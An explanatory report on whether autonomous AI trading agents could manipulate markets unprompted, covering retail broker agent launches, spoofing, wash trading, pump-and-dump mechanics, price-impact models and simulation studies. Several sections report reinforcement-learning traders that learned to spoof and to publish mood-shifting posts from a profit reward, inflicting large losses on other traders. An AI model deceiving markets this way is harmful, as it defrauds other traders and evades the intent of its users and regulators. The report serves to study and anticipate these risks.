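# Market manipulation by autonomous AI trading agents that were never told to manipulate

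## AI agents that trade for their users, and three ways to manipulate a market

Market manipulation means misleading other traders about an asset's supply, demand or price so that the manipulator can buy it for less or sell it for more. In the familiar cases, a person placed deceptive orders or spread false news, or wrote a program to do so. In 2026, several brokers began letting customers hand their accounts to AI agents that pursue a goal such as "grow this portfolio" without needing approval for each order. This report examines whether such an agent could come to manipulate a market without being told to.

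This report discusses two kinds of trading program. A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to pursue a goal stated in words. It repeatedly reads market data and places or cancels orders through software tools. A learning trader learns to trade by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward such as profit, a method known as reinforcement learning. Brokers now offer language-model agents to the public, but much of the older research is about learning traders, and findings about one kind do not necessarily apply to the other.

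### The limit order book

Most stock exchanges and large crypto exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, which is a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, each with a price and quantity. The book for an invented stock might look like this.

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.05 | 400 |
| Sell | $10.03 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 300 |
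| Buy | $9.99 | 500 |
| Buy | $9.97 | 400 |

The bid is the highest price any buyer offers ($10.00), and the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept ($10.02). The spread is the difference between them, two cents.

A limit order specifies the worst price the trader will accept. No one in the book above is selling at $10.01, so a limit order to buy 100 shares at that price waits in the book and becomes the new bid. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades at once against the orders already waiting. In the same book, a market order to buy 400 shares takes the 200 offered at $10.02 and 200 of the 300 offered at $10.03, for an average price of $10.025. This raises the ask by one cent, to $10.03. That rise is the order's price impact, the change in price that a trade or a displayed order causes.

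On most exchanges, orders at the same price fill in the order they arrive. A trader can cancel an order at any time before it fills, usually for free, and doing so is not suspicious. Dealers who quote prices all day have to withdraw old quotes whenever news arrives, and most orders on modern stock exchanges end in cancellation rather than a trade.

An order can move a market without being filled, because traders watch the quantities in the orders as well as the prices. Here buyers want 1,200 shares and sellers offer 900, which is close to balanced. If the buying side suddenly grew to 6,200, many people and programs would expect the price to rise and would hurry to buy.

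### One cycle of a trading agent

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies and found a common design in which the agent perceives the market, consults a memory, reasons, executes a trade and takes in the result. A single pass through these steps might go as follows.

A user deposits $5,000 and tells the agent to grow the money while avoiding large losses. Software around the model sends it that instruction, the current holdings, the prices in the book above, a few headlines, and notes from earlier passes. The model writes that the stock has fallen without bad news and that a small purchase fits the goal. It then issues a tool call, a structured request that a program outside the model carries out, to buy 100 shares with a limit of $10.01. The broker's server checks that the account holds enough money and sends the order on. The model then receives a short text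 with an order number and a statement that nothing has filled yet.

A minute later the software starts the next pass with fresh prices. If the stock now trades at $10.06, the model can leave its order where it is, cancel it or replace it with a higher one. Once the order fills, the outcome goes into the notes and affects the model's later reasoning. An agent needs all of these abilities for ordinary trading, and they are also enough for it to spoof.

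An older trading algorithm follows rules that a programmer wrote. It might buy 100 shares when the price drops 3% below its 20-day average and sell them when the price returns to that average. It may run far faster than a language model, but it can't choose its own methods, so it places deceptive orders only if someone programmed it to.

A learning trader develops its strategy through training, without preset trading rules or verbal instructions. At each step, it receives numbers (prices, quantities, its own holdings) and picks from a fixed list of actions, such as buying one lot, posting an order two cents below the bid or cancelling an order. It then gets a reward, typically the change in the value of its account. At first it acts more or less at random, but over thousands or millions of rounds, training makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. The designer chooses the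 reward and the list of actions.

A language-model agent starts out with knowledge of how manipulation works and that it is illegal, because its training text includes textbooks, financial news and court cases. The distinction between these agents and learning traders is not absolute, since Xia and colleagues list reinforcement learning, along with examples and feedback in the prompt, among the ways developers adapt language-model agents. Still, an experiment in which a program with no prior knowledge learns to trade only from profit provides little evidence about language-model agents, and experiments on language-model agents provide little evidence about such programs.

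The same survey found that of the 80 studies that tested an agent's trades in a historical, simulated or live market, only 47 reported explicit transaction costs, and only 47 reported how an order turned into a trade. These omissions are a reason to read published trading results with care. Manipulation depends on the agent's own orders moving the price, and a study without rules for execution cannot show whether they do.

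### Who can use such agents

Robinhood, a US broker, opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on 27 May 2026. According to its launch statement (Robinhood, 2026), each agent uses a dedicated account, separate from the rest of the customer's portfolio, and can spend only what the customer has put there. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that links AI models to outside tools and data. Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks* named Claude and ChatGPT among the assistants that can use the connection. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Agents show previews of orders "when appropriate", but according to the disclosures under the launch statement, an agent may trade without the customer's input on each transaction, at the customer's own risk.

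At launch the agents could trade only stocks. Robinhood had added options by July, The Information reported, and later added crypto, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*. Crypto matters more for manipulation than its share of trading would suggest, because it trades around the clock and many smaller tokens have very thin order books.

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside the app itself, which removed the need for technical skill. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but can switch this requirement off. The company also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, including overnight if the customer chooses. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user named the agent and chose among models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Roberts,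 roughly 29 million customers would get access.

Far fewer have taken it up, though the number is growing quickly. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July. By late September, Robinhood counted over 150,000 customers with one, about one in 200. In late October, its chief executive told investors that these accounts held more than $250 million, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,700 per customer with an agent account if the September count still held, and less if it had risen.

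Robinhood announced that agents were using its tools nearly 30 million times a day. Roberts described this as "transacting", which is inaccurate because the count includes requests for a price or a list of holdings. The widely repeated figure works out to about 200 requests per customer per day, and it is unknown how many of those were orders. A Robinhood vice president told The Information in July that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research. Others were testing an agent against their own trading, or several agents against one another.

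Other brokers have moved in the same direction at different speeds. In June, Interactive Brokers, a large global broker, connected its accounts to Claude but required the client to approve every trade. Four months later, it made that approval optional. Interactive Brokers (2026) announced "autonomous trading" across more than 75,000 listed stocks, options and exchange-traded funds, and *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (Bulusu, 2026) confirmed that connected AI can submit orders without approval of each one. The crypto exchange Coinbase launched a comparable service in June, and the German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to AI assistants, according to *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (The News International, 2026). Crowdfund Insider also lists Webull, Public.com and eToro.

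Charles Schwab, with $13.33 trillion in client assets, has been more careful. Its pilot began in October with a single AI model, which is not allowed to move money in client accounts, and the firm blocks unauthorized agents that try to sign in as clients, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

Professional traders are sceptical that agents will replace them soon. They cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. These traders have an obvious stake in the answer. Their doubts also concern institutional desks, where one order can be many times larger than a typical retail agent's entire account, and have little bearing on what retail customers are already doing.

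The small size of retail accounts limits the harm that any one of them could do. An agent with $1,700 will not move the price of Ford, but it might well move the price of a token that trades a few hundred dollars an hour. The potential harm also depends on where an order goes. Robinhood earns money by sending customers' orders to trading firms as well as to exchanges. An order that a trading firm fills directly never appears in the public order book, so it can't mislead anyone there, while a limit order waiting on an exchange is visible to everyone.

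### Spoofing, wash trading and pump-and-dump

Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they fill, usually to fake demand or supply. In the order book above, a trader who wants to sell 200 shares could sell them at once for $10.00 each. Instead, the trader offers them at $10.02, behind the 200 shares already waiting at that price, and then displays an order to buy 5,000 shares at $9.99. Buyers now appear to want 6,200 shares, so other traders expect the price to rise and buy everything on offer at $10.02, including the trader's 200 shares. The trader then cancels the order for 5,000. The gain is two cents a share, or $4 in all, and a program could repeat this all day.

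Layering is a variant that spreads the deceptive orders over several prices. The same trader might post orders to buy 1,000 shares at each of five prices from $9.99 down to $9.95. No single order stands out, but together they make demand look as large as one big order would.

A wash trade is a trade with no real change of ownership, made to create the appearance of activity. For example, someone with two accounts offers 500 shares at $10.01 from one and buys them with the other. Trading the shares back and forth twenty times adds 10,000 shares to the day's reported volume, and the person still owns what they started with, minus fees. "Self-match" is a broader, more neutral term for any fill in which the same account is both buyer and seller. Some self-matches are wash trades, and others are mistakes.

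In a pump-and-dump, the manipulator pushes up the price of something they hold, by trading or by talk, and then sells it. Suppose a person buys 50,000 shares of a tiny company at an average of 50 cents, posts invented rumours of a takeover, and sells to the people who believe them at an average of 90 cents. The profit is $20,000, and the buyers are left with shares that drift back toward 50 cents. An agent that can only place orders can't spread rumours, though it could still push up the price by buying. A customer's own agent may also have a browser or a social media account, which would let it spread rumours too.

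Retail agents could just as easily be the victims of manipulation. One of the data services that Robinhood offers them detects stocks that are getting attention on social media, and pump-and-dump schemes depend on buyers who, like an agent using this data to pick stocks, buy whatever people are talking about.

### What "stumbling into" manipulation can mean

An agent that nobody told to manipulate could end up doing something that looks like it in three quite different ways.

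An AI trading agent could learn by trial and error that manipulation is profitable. For example, an agent that has to sell stock might act randomly at first and happen to place large buy orders that it withdraws a few seconds later. Sales made while those orders are displayed bring in slightly more money, so training reinforces the whole sequence, and after enough rounds the agent spoofs routinely. It can learn this without any concept of deception or even of other traders, but only in a market that reacts to displayed orders. It can't learn this from a replay of old prices, because recorded prices stay the same whatever the agent does.

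It could also choose manipulation as a means to its goal. A language model's training text describes spoofing in detail, so an agent trying to get a better price for its 200 shares could in principle reason its way to the large fake order without any practice. The same knowledge might also stop it, since it includes the prohibition and the penalties. Only experiments can establish how strongly an instruction to make money influences a given model compared with what it has read about the law.

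An agent's orders can also look manipulative when nothing in the agent aims at manipulation. Suppose an agent has one order waiting to sell 200 shares at $10.02, to take a profit, and another to buy 1,000 at $9.99 in case the price dips. The sell order fills. On its next pass, the model reads a worrying headline and cancels the buy order. In the exchange's records, this is hard to tell from the spoofing example above. An agent whose notes no longer list an old sell order may send a market order and buy from itself. In a thin market, an agent might mistake the price rise from its own purchases for a trend, buy more, and then sell near the top, which would look much like a pump-and-dump.

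One way to sort these cases is by whether the agent would have sent the order if no other trader could see it. The accidental agent would have, because it was trying to buy those 1,000 shares at $9.99 when it placed the order. A spoofing agent would not have, whether it learned the tactic or planned it, because a spoofing order has no use except its effect on other traders. Telling learned spoofing from planned spoofing takes evidence from inside the program, such as its training history or the reasoning it wrote before the order, and the exchange has neither. The exchange sees a large bid, a sale and a cancellation, which are not enough to prove spoofing under US law because the law treats it as a matter of intent.

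## When manipulation pays: how orders and trades move prices

An agent has a reason to manipulate a market only if doing so makes money. Where spoofing loses money, training on profit will make it rarer, and an agent that plans well won't choose it. Manipulation can make money when prices respond to the agent's own trades or displayed orders, or when someone pays for trading volume. The potential profit depends heavily on how much other people trade in the same market.

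### A round trip that profits from its own price impact

A round trip is a series of trades that begins and ends with no holdings. If a trader who doesn't know where the price is heading makes money on average from a round trip, the profit must come from the trader's own effect on the price. Financial economists call this price manipulation, whatever the trader intended. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) use a simple model of it in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*

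Let v be the number of lots traded in one step, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. Each trade shifts the market price permanently by

f(v) = θ · sign(v) · |v|^δ

Here θ sets the size of the shift, sign(v) is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, and δ controls how the shift grows with the order. If δ = 1, impact is linear, so five lots move the price five times as far as one lot. If δ = 0.5, five lots move it only √5, or about 2.24, times as far. The trader also pays a temporary cost, because an order of v lots executes at the previous market price plus κv. A larger order therefore gets a worse price, but this effect is gone by the next trade. The model also includes random price movements that average out to zero.

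Suppose the price starts at $100, θ is 1 cent, κ is 0.5 cent and a lot is one share. The trader buys one lot ten times and then sells five lots twice. The exponent δ affects only the sales, because each purchase is one lot and 1 raised to any power is 1. The first lot costs $100.005, each purchase raises the market price by a cent, and the tenth lot costs $100.095. After the ten purchases, the trader has spent $1,000.50 and the market price is $100.10.

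| | Linear impact (δ = 1) | Square-root impact (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First sale, price per lot | $100.075 | $100.075 |
| Market price afterwards | $100.050 | $100.078 |
| Second sale, price per lot | $100.025 | $100.053 |
| Market price at the end | $100.000 | $100.055 |
| Total received | $1,000.50 | $1,000.638 |
| Profit | 0 | 13.8 cents |

With square-root impact, ten small purchases raise the price by 10 cents, while two large sales lower it by only about 4.5 cents. The first sale therefore barely lowers the price the trader gets for the second. With linear impact, selling ten lots lowers the price by exactly as much as buying ten lots raised it, however the trader splits the orders.

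The profit of exactly zero in the linear case also depends on κ. Under linear impact, the expected profit of any round trip is (θ/2 − κ) times the sum of the squared order sizes. The θ/2 arises because each trade affects the price of every later one, which brings in the product of each pair of order sizes, with sales counted as negative. Since purchases and sales cancel out, these products add up to minus half the sum of squares. In the example κ is half of θ, so the expected profit is zero. If κ were any larger, every round trip would lose money on average.

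Square-root impact leaves slightly more room for profitable manipulation. The round trip in the table gains 43.8 cents from impact and loses 30 cents to temporary costs, so it would lose money if κ were above about 0.73 cents. Doubling every order cuts the profit from 13.8 cents to 3.9 cents, and tripling every order turns it into a loss of 42 cents, because the temporary cost grows faster with size than the gain does.

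### Why the round trip is harder in a real market

Ordinary price movements can easily hide a profit this small. Tsaknaki and colleagues ran the best version of this buy-slowly, sell-quickly strategy through 1,000 simulated markets, with every parameter known and with δ = 0.1, which favours the manipulator even more than a square root does. At a volatility based on Microsoft shares in April 2018, the average profit was 0.0032 and the standard deviation was 0.1442, about 45 times as large. That average was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The profit became detectable when they cut volatility to about an eighth of that level. A learning trader would have to detect the same small profit amid the same price movements.

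The model's permanent, trade-by-trade impact is also questionable. Researchers have repeatedly found that prices in real markets move in proportion to the square root of the total size of an order that a trader splits into pieces, and *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found this again in 178 days of trading in Apple shares. Under this relation, buying ten lots one at a time should raise the price by about √10, or 3.2, times the impact of one lot, not ten times as in the example. Most of the advantage of buying in small pieces and selling in large ones then disappears.

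Real impact also fades after the trading stops, which lowers the price at which the manipulator can sell. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) cites models in which impact settles at about two thirds of its peak, and Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive Market Impact*, derives a decline of 50% to 60%. In Bonart's theory, impact is also linear at low trading rates, which are typical of most retail accounts. Theorists still disagree about the shape of impact. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) notes that impact is linear and permanent in a classic model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which a dealer sets prices against a better-informed trader. The round trip is best read as proof that a market can reward this behaviour, but as weak evidence that today's stock markets do.

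### Moving a price to win a bet on it

A trader who has bet on a price can lose money on the trades that move it and still come out ahead. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window higher than it started. Seconds before the close, Bitcoin is a dollar below its starting price. Buying enough Bitcoin to raise the price by two dollars might lose the trader a few hundred dollars once the price falls back, but the contracts would pay $10,000 instead of nothing.

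Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain, launched such a contract in February 2026. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, compared Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, before and after the launch. Net order flow in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The rise was almost four times as large in windows where the contract's odds were close to even, when a small price move could decide the outcome. In those windows, about a quarter of the price move reversed within ten seconds, as one would expect if traders were pushing the price rather than acting on news.

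Dai and colleagues then looked at the roughly 1,600 windows with the heaviest late trading. When the late trades went against a side priced at a 90% to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They attribute $8.2 million of profit over two months to 821 wallets, an average of about $10,000 each.

That sum is weaker evidence than the trading pattern, because the study chose those wallets by their profits in the suspicious windows, and any group chosen for having won will look skilled. The trading pattern doesn't depend on who won. It also largely disappeared in August, when Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price over the final 60 seconds. Under that rule, a ten-second push moves the settlement price only a sixth as far.

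This reward may be easier for an AI agent to reach than the round trip's, because the payoff is large, arrives within minutes and depends on a single well-timed order. A learning trader would have to be able to trade in both markets, and a language-model agent would need tools for both.

### How much a displayed order moves the price

Spoofing depends on the effect of orders that have not traded. The usual measure of a lopsided order book is its imbalance,

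I = (B − A) / (B + A)

where B is the quantity that buyers want and A is the quantity that sellers offer. It runs from −1, when there are only sellers, to +1, when there are only buyers. With 30 lots on each side, I is 0. If someone displays 60 extra lots to buy, B becomes 90 and I rises to 60/120 = 0.5.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well imbalance predicts the next price move in five Nasdaq stocks on 21 June 2012. For every second of the day except the first and last ten minutes, it compared the imbalance at the three best prices on each side with the change in the midpoint between bid and ask over the next second. The change was measured in half-spreads (half the gap between bid and ask). For Microsoft, the midpoint rose by an average of 0.48 half-spreads per unit of imbalance, so an imbalance of 0.5 predicts a rise of 0.24 half-spreads. Microsoft's spread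 was usually one cent that day, so the predicted rise is about an eighth of a cent per share.

Intel's slope was 0.35, while the slopes for Apple, Amazon and Google were 0.03 or less. Much of that difference comes from the unit, since the last three had spreads of several cents. Measured in cents, all five slopes were between 0.13 and 0.24.

The data cover one day in 2012 and show only that, in these five stocks, a lopsided order book tended to come just before a price move in the same direction. The margins of error cover only variation within that day, so the slope might be quite different on another day, let alone in 2026. More importantly, the figures are correlations. A book full of genuine buy orders predicts a rise partly because those buyers, and others like them, go on to buy, while a fake order imitates that demand without adding any buyers.

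To test for a causal effect, Nandi and colleagues used ABIDES, a market simulator in which 1,116 simple trading programs set the price by reacting to one another. Once a minute, a probe displayed a large order just behind the best price, recorded the midpoint for five seconds and then cancelled the order. The researchers compared each run with an otherwise identical one without these orders.

| Displayed quantity, relative to the usual quantity at the best price | Added imbalance | Predicted move after 1 second (Microsoft slope) | Measured move |
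|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 2× | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 6× | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The display moved the price, and for the two smaller sizes the effect was close to the prediction. But the effect did not grow with size, so the largest display moved the price well under half as far as the Microsoft slope predicts. A display five ticks (minimum price steps) behind the best price had almost no effect after one second. The displays near the best price were also partly filled, by 5 to 9 lots each time, so some of their effect probably came from real trading and not from other programs reading the order book.

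Even where displayed orders move prices, spoofing need not be profitable. In their own simulator, Nandi and colleagues had a computer search for sequences of displayed orders that gained the most from the price response. Each sequence also bought or sold at market prices, and most lost money overall because the spread they paid exceeded their gain from the response. A search for total profit might have done better, since this one maximised only the gain from the response. An honest program that patiently quoted prices on both sides gained more from the same response than any of the searched sequences. So neither a learning trader nor anyone reviewing its results can tell which displays were deceptive just from the extra profit a well-placed display brings.

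### When wash trading pays

A wash trade earns nothing in itself. If someone sells $1,000 of a token from one of their accounts to another and each side pays a 0.1% fee, they lose $2. They also risk a stranger's order matching one of theirs first. The trade is profitable only if the volume brings a reward worth more than $2, such as a rebate, free tokens or a higher place in a ranking that attracts real customers.

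Polymarket once combined several of these conditions. It charged no trading fees, did not check its customers' identities, ranked markets on its home page by volume, and had users hoping for an "airdrop", a handout of new tokens to past traders. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, searched its full trading record for groups of wallets that kept opening and closing positions almost entirely with one another. They classified nearly 25% of all volume up to October 2025 as likely wash trading. The share peaked near 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. These are estimates, because no record exists of which trades were fake. The suspicious groups typically lost money to outsiders who intercepted their trades, which suggests they expected a reward from somewhere else.

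Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, used a narrower test that counts only trades with the same party on both sides. Across 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026, the median share was 1% and the highest was 22%. Dubach treats these figures as a lower bound. The test misses groups of cooperating wallets, so the difference from the earlier estimate doesn't show that wash trading declined. More recent cases suggest that it continued in some markets. Wired, as quoted in Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026), reported $284 million of questionable trades on an Ethiopian election. In a Romanian election market, suspected wash trades at times made up 99.6% of the volume. Polymarket told Wired that it had blocked the accounts involved in the Ethiopian trades.

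Whether wash trading is profitable depends heavily on how rewards are designed. When users on X accused the US prediction market Kalshi of inflated volume in September, Kalshi (2026) replied that it pays professional traders a flat fee for keeping orders in the book, regardless of volume. It also refunds some members' trading fees, but never more than they paid. Kalshi was defending itself, but the distinction is sound. A full refund makes wash trading free but not profitable, whereas a payment per trade can make it profitable.

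The two kinds of agent would respond differently to such rewards. For a learning trader whose reward is the change in its account value, a wash trade produces a small loss, and an airdrop months later comes too late for it to learn from. A language-model agent may have read about airdrops and could plan for one before ever receiving one. In an ordinary stock account that pays nothing for volume, neither agent has a financial reason to trade with itself, so any self-match there is probably accidental.

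### What a small account can move

The square-root relation gives a rough idea of what a retail agent could do by trading. The expected price move is

I = Y · σ · √(Q/V)

where I now stands for the price move and not for imbalance, Q is the value of the purchase, V is the value traded in a normal day and σ is the typical daily price change. Y is a constant, usually between 0.5 and 1. The Apple study found 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. The table below uses 0.7 and a purchase of $1,700, roughly the average balance of a Robinhood agent account this autumn. The three markets are invented.

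| Market | Traded per day | Typical daily change | Move from a $1,700 purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in a very large company | $10 billion | 1.5% | 0.0004% |
| Thinly traded share | $200,000 | 4% | 0.26% |
| Small crypto token | $7,200 | 10% | 3.4% |

For a $200 share in the large company, the price moves by less than a tenth of a cent, which is lost in rounding. In the thin share, the agent would gain at most $4.40 even if it could sell everything at the raised price, and a 1% spread would cost it $17. In the token, the most it could gain is about $58, which might exceed the costs if other buyers followed the price up. If nobody followed, the agent's own sale would push the price back down. The token figure is the least certain of the three because it comes from applying a relation measured in busy markets to a nearly empty one.

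A small account is even more limited as a spoofer. The deceptive order in the first section's example, for 5,000 shares at $9.99, would need almost $50,000, and a broker that checks for available cash would reject it from an account with $1,700. That account could display an order for at most 170 shares, which would raise the imbalance in the example's order book from 0.14 to 0.21.

Liquidity, the ease with which people can trade without moving the price, also affects how a spoofer can make money. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated nine markets, each with a market maker, a dealer who always offers to buy and sell. The markets differed only in how closely the market maker placed its orders around the asset's value. A spoofer placed a fake buy order for 200 units just below the best bid and made a real offer to sell one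 unit. Half of the ordinary traders used recent orders to estimate which prices were likely to result in a trade. When they saw a mass of unfilled buy orders, they concluded that low bids would fail, so they bid higher.

Spoofing made money in all nine markets, but far more in the illiquid ones. The spoofer's most profitable asking price was 10 ticks above its estimate of the asset's value in the most liquid market and 140 ticks above it in the least liquid. The market maker's sell orders explain the difference. They give the other traders evidence that low bids can succeed, and they undercut the spoofer, so buyers who have raised their bids trade with the market maker first. The spoofers in this study were programmed to spoof, so the results show how profitable spoofing was but not whether a program would discover it without being told to.

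Faster spoofers also earned more. Gu and colleagues compared a spoofer that updated its orders about every 50 time steps with one that did so about every 170. The faster one earned 34.5% more in the most liquid market but only 12.6% more in the least liquid. The slower one's fake buy orders were filled more often because it couldn't cancel them in time. A language-model agent that acts only once a minute has the same weakness, which would matter least in an illiquid market.

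Agents may also act alike without coordinating, because many run on the same few models and read the same headlines. By the same formula, if a hundred $1,700 accounts bought the thinly traded share on the same day, they would move its price by about 2.6%, ten times as far as one account would. No agent in the group could manipulate the market alone, but each would see a price rise that their combined buying had caused.

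## Learning traders that discover manipulation from profit alone

Researchers have built several simulated markets in which manipulation is profitable and trained AI traders in them with little guidance beyond a reward for making money. In most cases, the AI trader learned some form of manipulation. How far these results apply to real markets depends on who else was trading in the simulation and what actions the AI trader could take.

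### How Q-learning credits a sequence of actions

The simplest method in these experiments, Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a situation and an action. Each entry, Q, estimates the total reward that will follow if the trader takes that action in that situation and acts well afterwards. After every action, the program updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + α · (r + γ · best next Q)

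Here r is the reward from the latest action, and "best next Q" is the highest entry for the trader's new situation. The number α sets how much a new experience counts relative to old ones, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes tries another at random, and does so less often as training goes on.

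Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and every entry starts at zero. A trader that holds stock displays a large bid, which earns nothing in itself. Other traders push the price up, and the trader sells for a gain of $50. The entry for selling with the bid displayed and the price up rises to 5. The next time the trader displays a bid and the price rises, the entry for displaying it rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.45. If the price rises every time, the two entries approach 50 and 45. If selling without the display would gain only $10, the trader will learn to display the bid first.

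### Learning to spoof

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, described spoofing in terms of reinforcement learning, but the trader in their model had nothing to discover. They represented an investor's progress toward a target as a small grid with one blocked square, which stood for an asset that was hard to trade. The trader's possible actions included a "manipulative buy" that moved the block out of the way. From one square, spoofing reached the target in two moves and honest trading took four. A standard calculation, using the full rules of the grid rather than trial and error, found manipulative actions optimal in most squares, often tied with honest ones.

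The researchers acknowledge that manipulation might not be optimal on other grids. When they raised the penalty for a manipulative action to as much as 4.53, against 1 for an ordinary move, only honest actions remained optimal. Making spoofing less reliable worked less well, since manipulation was still among the best actions in several squares even when the fake order succeeded only one time in ten.

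Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas later studied the order book in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023, revised 2025). Tsaknaki and colleagues cite the paper for its warning that a learning algorithm can settle on strategies that artificially move prices simply because they raise its profit.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave a learner ordinary trading actions and observed how it used them. He ran the market in ABIDES, the simulator that Nandi and colleagues later used to measure the effect of displayed orders, and filled it with 1,010 trading programs. Five hundred placed bids and offers at random around a private estimate of the stock's value, and another 500 traded when the market price differed from such an estimate. The other ten were fast traders that predicted the next price move from the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book.

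The learner saw up to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held stock, whether it had unfilled orders and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It could buy at the market price, post a bid slightly below the market, refresh that bid, cancel its open orders, sell everything or wait. Its reward was the dollar gain or loss whenever it sold its stock, less a small fee for each request to the exchange. No action was labelled "spoof", and posting a bid below the market is a normal way to buy cheaply.

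Byrd began with a learner that could only buy, sell or wait. After ten simulated days of training, it earned an average of $405 a day over the next ten and lost money on only 5% of days. With all six actions available, the learner earned $61,764 a day when its posted bids were for 2,500 shares, the size Byrd used to compare it with other traders. With smaller bids, it earned between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, with the peak at 1,500 shares.

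To judge whether the learner was spoofing, Byrd used a neural network he had trained to recognise a hand-written spoofing program from 20 consecutive order messages. The network's output, or activation, runs from 0 to 1. In the table below, the activation for the learner with all six actions is averaged over all bid sizes.

| Trader | Detector activation | Trader's daily profit | Daily result of a typical order-book follower |
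|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learner that can buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Hand-written spoofing rule | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learner with all six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |

Byrd had determined much of this outcome before the learner took its first action. He had already run hand-written spoofing programs through more than a thousand simulated days and confirmed that they made money from the order-book followers. He had also checked that a spoofing rule written with the learner's own six actions and seven yes-or-no facts was profitable. Those facts allow at most 128 situations, so the learner was searching a small table that he knew contained a profitable spoofing strategy. Byrd also set the size of the deceptive bids, so the learner didn't have to discover that they should be large. The learner's messages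 reached the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, hundreds of times faster than those of the quickest follower, which made it easier to cancel bids before anyone filled them.

The followers were very easy to exploit. By Byrd's figures, the ten of them together lost about $7 million a day to everyone else in the market when the learner displayed 2,500 shares. No trading firm would leave such a program running for a week. The learner itself collected less than 1% of that money, so a learner can evidently do far more damage than its own profit suggests. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand slower traders, who profited from distorted prices they had done nothing to cause.

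The gap between $405 and $61,764 is also a poor measure of what deception added, because the two learners differed in more than the ability to deceive. Only one could post a bid and wait for a lower price. Versions that Byrd trained to avoid activating the detector still earned about $20,000 a day, so either posting bids is quite profitable without spoofing or the detector misses some spoofing.

The detector may be unreliable because its final version uses only whether each message places or cancels an order and whether that order is to buy or sell. It ignores price and size, so it might also flag a trader who often cancelled genuine bids after a sale. The followers' losses are better evidence that the bids misled somebody. They rose from about $119,000 each when the learner displayed 750 shares to about $757,000 each when it displayed 2,500. Training the same learner in a market without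 the ten followers would have tested this directly, but Byrd always included them.

The learner also had rare but catastrophic losses. Byrd suggests these probably happened when another trader filled the bids it was displaying, leaving it with shares that an honest buyer would have wanted.

### Learning to talk up a holding

A pump-and-dump that relies on talk requires a trader that can publish. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, built one by connecting a learning trader to a small language model. The learner made every decision and the language model only turned one of its outputs into prose, so this is not a language-model agent, despite the title.

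That output was a number between −1 and 1. The software translated it into words such as "extremely negative" and prompted Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, to write a post based on recent orders, as an opinionated stock analyst with that view of the stock. Llama was not given the learner's holdings, nor was the learner told what its number meant. A second output set how many shares to buy or sell, up to a holding of 1,000 shares in either direction, and the reward was the percentage change in the portfolio's value. Because both outputs vary continuously, a table can't hold the estimates, so Byrd used a method in which one neural network picks the actions and two others estimate how much reward they will bring.

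Byrd simulated the market by replaying every Nasdaq order for eight stocks and one fund on five days through a simulated exchange. Replayed orders cannot respond to a learner, so he added a trader that could. About once a minute, this trader randomly sampled recent posts, had a second language model label each as positive, neutral or negative, and traded on the assumption that the price would follow the prevailing mood. Byrd had generated most of the posts in the feed in advance from the replayed orders.

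The learner made an average of $533 per trial when it shared a market with the mood-following trader but could not post. When its posts entered the feed, the average rose by about 50%, to $803. It rose for seven of the nine symbols and fell for Google and Palantir. Byrd concludes that the learner set the tone of its posts to push the other trader in a profitable direction, although he had given it no goal beyond its reward. One of the posts accused other traders of a pump-and-dump.

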